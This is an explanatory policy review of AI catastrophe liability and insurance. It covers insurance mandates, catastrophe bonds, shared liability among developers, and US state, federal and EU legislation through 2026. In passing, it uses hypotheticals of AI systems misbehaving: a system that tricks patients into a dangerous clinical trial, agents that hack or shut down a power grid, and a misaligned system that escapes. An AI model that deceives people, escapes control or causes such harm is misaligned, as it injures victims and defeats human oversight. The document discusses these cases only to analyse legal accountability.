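Competition gives insurers less reason to look for safer methods, because an insurer that pays to find one may lose customers to a rival that copies it and charges less. Where victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may also gain more by paying for lawyers than for safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of cyber insurance. After some attacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might be evidence of negligence. The company then learns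 less about how to prevent the next attack.

Trout did not want to guess how much developers might one day owe, so he tested whether they could pay $20 billion, the limit of commercial cover. The largest single policies, held by airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and Trout found no sign that any company's policies add up to more than $20 billion. Since the largest technology companies could pay that much themselves, the reasons for making them buy insurance are the insurer's scrutiny and the premium.

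How closely insurers would scrutinize developers depends on how the insurance mandate is written. If many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, Trout expects that insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes where the law let them, and that Google and Microsoft would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have no independence from it. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and would ban captives.

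No insurer would currently sell them that much cover. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, at least 20 times the nuclear rate. Trout expects cover to run out well before $2 billion, probably not far past $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies offer joint cover if they refused.

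A mutual would have engineers who understand the technology and a reason to pay for research that helps all its members. Trout says it would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. But if its only members were five overly optimistic developers, the mutual would probably be too optimistic as well. Compulsory insurance is supposed to bring in a more cautious outsider, and joint cover from insurance companies would do that better, even at a higher price.

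Trout was partly answering Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI risk in a way that rewards safety. Trout accepts that premiums may depend mainly on crude measures such as a company's size and how widely it deploys its models. Such premiums would discourage reckless expansion but, like a tax on computing power, would charge careful and careless developers the same. Insurers could partly make up for this by refusing to cover developers that lack particular safeguards.

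Trout is less worried about the lack of past losses, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system but not a nuclear reactor. Trout also finds that insurers have usually priced catastrophes well when they knew they were covering them, but failed when they hadn't thought of the danger. For example, most commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge before the September 11, 2001 attacks, which cost insurers $32.5 billion.

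### The market in 2026

Insurers are now withdrawing from much more ordinary AI risks. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

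Munich Re has insured businesses against declining AI model performance since 2018, and newer specialist companies such as Armilla and AIUC sell or arrange cover for other AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that some threats now have explicit cover, while many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The comparison relies mostly on what insurers say publicly, so actual claims may turn out differently.

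Insurers' main concern is that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Normally, they can pay the few customers who have an accident in a given year from the premiums of the many who don't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. AIUC led the report, and its authors include Weil and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of them therefore work for companies that sell insurance or might have to buy it.

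| Limit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy for one customer (CSIS) | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover (CSIS) | about $300 million |
| Cover for AI catastrophes before supply probably fails (Trout) | about $500 million |
| Most that any company's policies add up to (Trout) | $20 billion |
| Disaster that would strain the private market (Trout and colleagues) | low tens of billions |

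Even ordinary lawsuits can cost developers more than they can insure. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies worth billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on safety standards. For larger disasters, they suggest government backstops, in which the state covers losses above what private insurers can pay. A federal program of this kind revived terrorism insurance after 2001, but evidence suggests it also created moral hazard.

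### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and they already use it to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. Investors would buy a bond, and a separate legal entity would hold their money in safe assets while the developer paid them a yearly return. If a predefined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards paying for the damage, and the investors would lose some or all of it. Regulators could make developers issue such bonds as a condition of their licence.

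Reti and Weil have no past disasters to estimate from, so they assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors in new and poorly understood risks demand much more than their expected loss, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the bonds' value a year. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

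Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so a careful developer would pay less than a careless one of the same size. But someone has to measure the danger well enough to build the index. Trout and colleagues argue that bonds can't replace inspecting and testing developers, who know far more about their systems than investors do. Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers for the bonds would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume, but it could equally mean that investors have no idea how high the risk is.

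Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices. Investors in a catastrophe bond covering AI would then lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time, so they would want a higher return or would have to bet against technology companies to protect themselves. Victims' compensation would be more secure, because the investors would have handed over the money years earlier.

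Moral hazard depends on what triggers the payment. If the bond paid out whenever an AI system gained access to too many resources, the money would come quickly, but the developer might receive more than the accident cost it. Waiting for a court to award damages would prevent overpayment but take years. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. They also consider a trigger based on losses across the industry, which would avoid arguments over whose system was at fault but make each developer less careful about its own system.

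### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, its rivals would pay the rest, in shares based on how risky each was. Reactor owners' contributions under Price-Anderson work in a similar way, though they are equal and have a fixed limit.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. Its rivals would have to pay the remaining $4 trillion, so they face an expected cost of $40 billion. A rival responsible for 20% of that cost expects to lose $8 billion and has reason to spend up to that much on preventing the disaster. It might share its safety tools, or demand that the other developer accept outside audits. Friedman would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

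The dangerous developer still expects to lose only $10 billion, although the expected harm is $50 billion. The rest of the incentive falls on companies that don't control its decisions, so the plan works only if they can learn what it is doing and put effective pressure on it. Competitors usually guard this information closely. Each developer would also be tempted to leave the policing to the others.

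Friedman's proposal doesn't require loss data to set a premium, but it does require a way to divide the bill among developers. The suggested formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, so making the same model safer doesn't reduce a developer's share. To limit moral hazard, the simplest version requires the developer responsible for the harm to spend everything it has before the others pay. But bankruptcy could pass that developer's staff and technology to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers having the others pay sooner and letting the developer repay them over time.

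Correlated losses are a bigger problem for this plan than for bonds. If a company worth $1.75 trillion caused a disaster that killed a million people, its rivals would owe more than $8 trillion. Several of those rivals are worth trillions, but their shares would also fall after the disaster, and the bill could bankrupt them one after another. The plan would work better for a disaster that cost a few hundred billion dollars more than a small developer could pay.

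### Extinction

All of these sources of money are too small to cover extinction, even if a court survived to collect from them. The table shows what a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost each of them on average.

| Who pays | Most they could lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in the first bonds | $500 million | $500 |
| Commercial insurers | $20 billion | $20,000 |
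| A developer worth $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 million |
| All developers, if worth $20 trillion together | $20 trillion | $20 million |

The expected harm is $80 billion. Even an insurer that perfectly assessed the risk of extinction would have almost no reason to charge for it.

Insurers might reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout argues that measures against smaller catastrophes will also help against extinction to the extent that the two share causes. Better security, for example, could stop criminals from stealing a model to attack a power grid, and could also make it harder for a misaligned system to escape. But insurers have most reason to look for failures that will lead to claims, and the most dangerous systems may not produce any. Trout relies on the government fee to address extinction itself.

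## What legislators have taken up

No legislature has adopted Trout's government fee or Weil's punitive damages. Strict liability has attracted the most interest of any part of these plans, and lawmakers in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that would impose it on AI developers. None of those bills had left committee by December 2026. Weil worked with lawmakers in both states, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

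### Rhode Island's human-conduct test

The latest version is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), known as H 8052. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only if the victim shows that the system's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done the same thing. The bill excludes defamation.

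A similar rule already applies to employers. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can usually collect from the delivery company without proving that it hired or trained the driver badly. Under H 8052, a cyclist hit by a self-driving car that ran a red light would not have to find a flaw in how the developer trained it. This addresses Weil's complaint that victims can't name a precaution that would have prevented their injury.

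Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these, a court would presume that the system had the same mental state as a person who acted the same way in similar circumstances. If that person would have meant to deceive someone, for example, the court would presume that the system did too. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

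The system in Weil's clinical-trial example would meet this test, since a human researcher who tricked patients into a dangerous trial would commit fraud. The patients could recover the $100 million they lost, but the developer would not owe the other $80 billion, because the bill covers only injuries that happen.

The developer also owes nothing under the bill if a user, or a company that modified the system, intended the conduct or negligently caused it. This excludes most deliberate misuse. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus, the victims could sue the developer only under existing law. The exclusion also gives developers a reason to blame their customers. In the clinical trial, the developer might argue that the drug company was negligent to let an AI system recruit patients unsupervised.

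A developer has two further defenses. It can show that its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, for example because a competent radiologist would also have missed the tumor that the system missed. Or it can show that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the system did worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime for a human. Both defenses overlap with the original test, but the developer has the burden of proving them.

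The previous year's bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), or H 5224, used the same test but was much narrower. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with versions derived from them, and it protected only people who weren't using the model. It also excluded conduct that the user could reasonably have anticipated, which would have protected developers more as their models' faults became better known.

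The 2026 bill, H 8052, is in one way more favorable to developers than the 2025 bill, H 5224. Under H 5224, meeting the human standard was a defense only to strict liability, so a victim could still sue for negligence. H 8052 makes it an "absolute defense", even to claims under existing law. Suppose a developer knew of a cheap change that would let its system find tumors that radiologists miss, and didn't make it. A patient might be able to sue for negligence today, but under H 8052 the developer would win by showing that a radiologist would have missed the tumor too. Developers would then have little legal reason to make their systems safer than people. The defenses also refer to a "covered model", a term that H 8052 never defines and that seems to be left over from the 2025 bill.

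Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored S 358, the Senate version of Rhode Island's AI liability bill, said in the General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) that it focused narrowly on accidental harm. Weil endorsed the legislation in the same piece as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". The bill is considerably milder than the strict liability he proposed for abnormally dangerous activities, which would make a developer pay even if its system had behaved as a careful person would.

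Committees held all three bills "for further study": H 5224 in February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), S 358 in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025), and H 8052 on March 26, 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026).

New York's A 8833 follows the 2025 version. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) summarizes the bill as covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train and only injuries to non-users. The bill's last recorded step was a referral to the science and technology committee in January 2026.

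### Industry's objections

TechNet (2026), a lobby group for about 100 technology businesses, objected that H 8052 would remove the incentive to invest in safety, since a careful developer would be as liable as a careless one. The objection is wrong for any harm the developer can afford to pay for. A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages saves $50 million by halving its accidents, whether or not a court looks at its precautions.

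TechNet had a stronger objection to the definition of a developer. H 8052 has no size threshold, so a student who fine-tunes a small model would be strictly liable for it. Weil argues for strict liability because frontier models are unusually dangerous, which a small billing program is not. A developer that published a model could also be liable after strangers modified it, as long as the strangers were not at fault. H 5224 would not have made the student liable, though it too could have held large developers liable for what others did with their published models.

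TechNet also called the human standard of care unworkable for models that do many different jobs. But a court would only have to consider the job the system was doing when it caused the injury. Comparing the system with a person is easy enough for driving or reading scans, but harder for work that no person does, such as holding a million conversations at once. TechNet also objected that nobody could trace an injury to a specific development decision, but H 8052 requires the victim to show only that the system's conduct caused the injury.

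The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that developers have little control over how businesses use their models, and that whoever controls a step should be liable for it. The bill partly reflects this view by excluding harm that a negligent user or intermediary caused. But if every user was careful and the system still committed fraud, the developer is probably the only party that could have prevented it. The coalition also feared that Rhode Island would lose access to the most advanced models. A state with about a million people has little leverage over developers, so a similar law in New York or California would matter much more.

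### Illinois SB 3444 and the ARCH Act

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced a bill that would have moved the law in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The disaster must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. Like Rhode Island's bill, SB 3444 applies a human standard to an AI system's conduct, but it does so to limit the developer's liability.

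To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its safety assessments. The bill lists the topics the protocol must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could skip these steps for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in risk between that model and one it had already evaluated.

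The shield would make some larger disasters cheaper for developers than smaller ones. A court could make a negligent developer pay in full if its agent did $900 million of criminal damage, but the developer would owe nothing if the damage were $1 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion could easily pay that amount, yet the shield would leave it as undeterred as a judgment-proof company.

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", Munis reported in April, and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* noted that the bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according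 to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it has not advanced since.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a template bill for state legislators in July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). The act would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide whether it is. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the draft defines as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

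| | Illinois SB 3444 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer causes a covered disaster | Owes nothing if it meets the conditions | Pays |
| Negligent developer causes one | Owes nothing if it meets the conditions | Pays |
| Terrorist builds a weapon with the model's help | Developer owes nothing if it meets the conditions | Developer pays if its model caused the harm |
| Harm below the threshold | Existing law applies | Existing law applies |
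| Compulsory insurance | None | None |

At $10 million a life, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, the same as the property threshold. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay for disasters up to 1,750 times that size, and within this range the Act would make developers pay for harm that victims now struggle to get compensated for. If a large developer publishes a model and someone else's version of it, such as a small company's, causes foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years, victims could collect from the large developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that frontier developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses, which is why the Act would void such contracts.

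However, the thresholds exclude most of the near misses that Weil's plan depends on. In the version of his clinical trial where 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, the total is $10 million, a hundredth of the property threshold, and the number of patients is well below 500. The patients would have to sue under existing law, usually by proving negligence. But the Act adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, so many small accidents by one developer could together reach a threshold. An agent that shut down a power grid for a day might also qualify, even if nobody died.

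The power-grid case is also where the draft comes closest to punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen. A state's attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. A court could in theory base the penalty on how much worse the accident might have been, but the draft contains no instruction to do so and no formula like Weil's.

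The Act doesn't require insurance either, even though its stated justification is that the harm could be too large for victims and other businesses to absorb or insure against. A developer could release a model without insurance and go bankrupt after a disaster. The Act also leaves out the change Weil wants in how courts value a death.

### Congress and the White House

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act" on October 7, 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties, the people a negative externality hurts, to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

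A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make both the developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The senators reason that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A small hack by an agent is a good example of a near miss, so this bill would probably apply to more of Weil's cases than the ARCH Act would. Criminal liability might also deter executives whose company couldn't pay the damages.

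Two older Senate bills concern more ordinary lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The RISE Act of 2025, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their products, except in cases of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

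The Trump administration prefers to leave AI harm to existing liability law. That law can at least apply to small accidents, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show, but it has the gaps that Weil wants to close.

Several federal proposals would override state AI laws, which could end the Rhode Island and New York efforts before any of those bills passed. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would almost certainly cover a state version of the ARCH Act, which singles out the development of frontier models. It probably would not cover ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone.

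In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail.

Two Senate drafts would override state rules and create a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would override certain state rules but let states provide stronger protection. Barnes & Thornburg thought this might leave much state law in place (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The second draft, which came from Senate negotiators in September, would also let the government block unsafe models,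 according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That power could stop a release that threatened extinction, but only if officials recognized the danger in time.

None of these federal proposals had become law by December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

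### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. People injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The previous directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective products at €70 million or more, and the new one removes that option. But in most cases a developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could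 have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter for AI systems whose failures surprise even experts. Developers also owe nothing under the directive for risks that haven't caused harm.

### What US states have enacted

California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's came first, in September 2025, after legislators dropped liability provisions (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The Illinois law, SB 315, is the most demanding of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (JURIST, 2026, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*).

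Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a state law that, from 2028, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit every year. The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law gives victims no new right to sue. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers. Because the fines apply only to violations, a developer that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk it still creates.

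The audits could still give juries some of the evidence they would need under a plan like Weil's, and they would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing.

| Measure | Proposed | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for AI developers | Rhode Island, New York, ARCH Act | No US state |
| Shield against liability for catastrophes | Illinois SB 3444 | No |
| Published safety plans and fines | Several states and Congress | California, New York, Illinois |
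| Annual independent audits | Illinois and Congress | Illinois |
| Punitive damages for unrealized risk | None of these bills | No |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | None of these bills | No |
| Tax on expected harm | None of these bills | No |

Illinois will also charge large developers fees and assessments. Like a Pigouvian tax, these are paid before any harm occurs, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as part of the filing requirements and mentions no link to how dangerous a model is.
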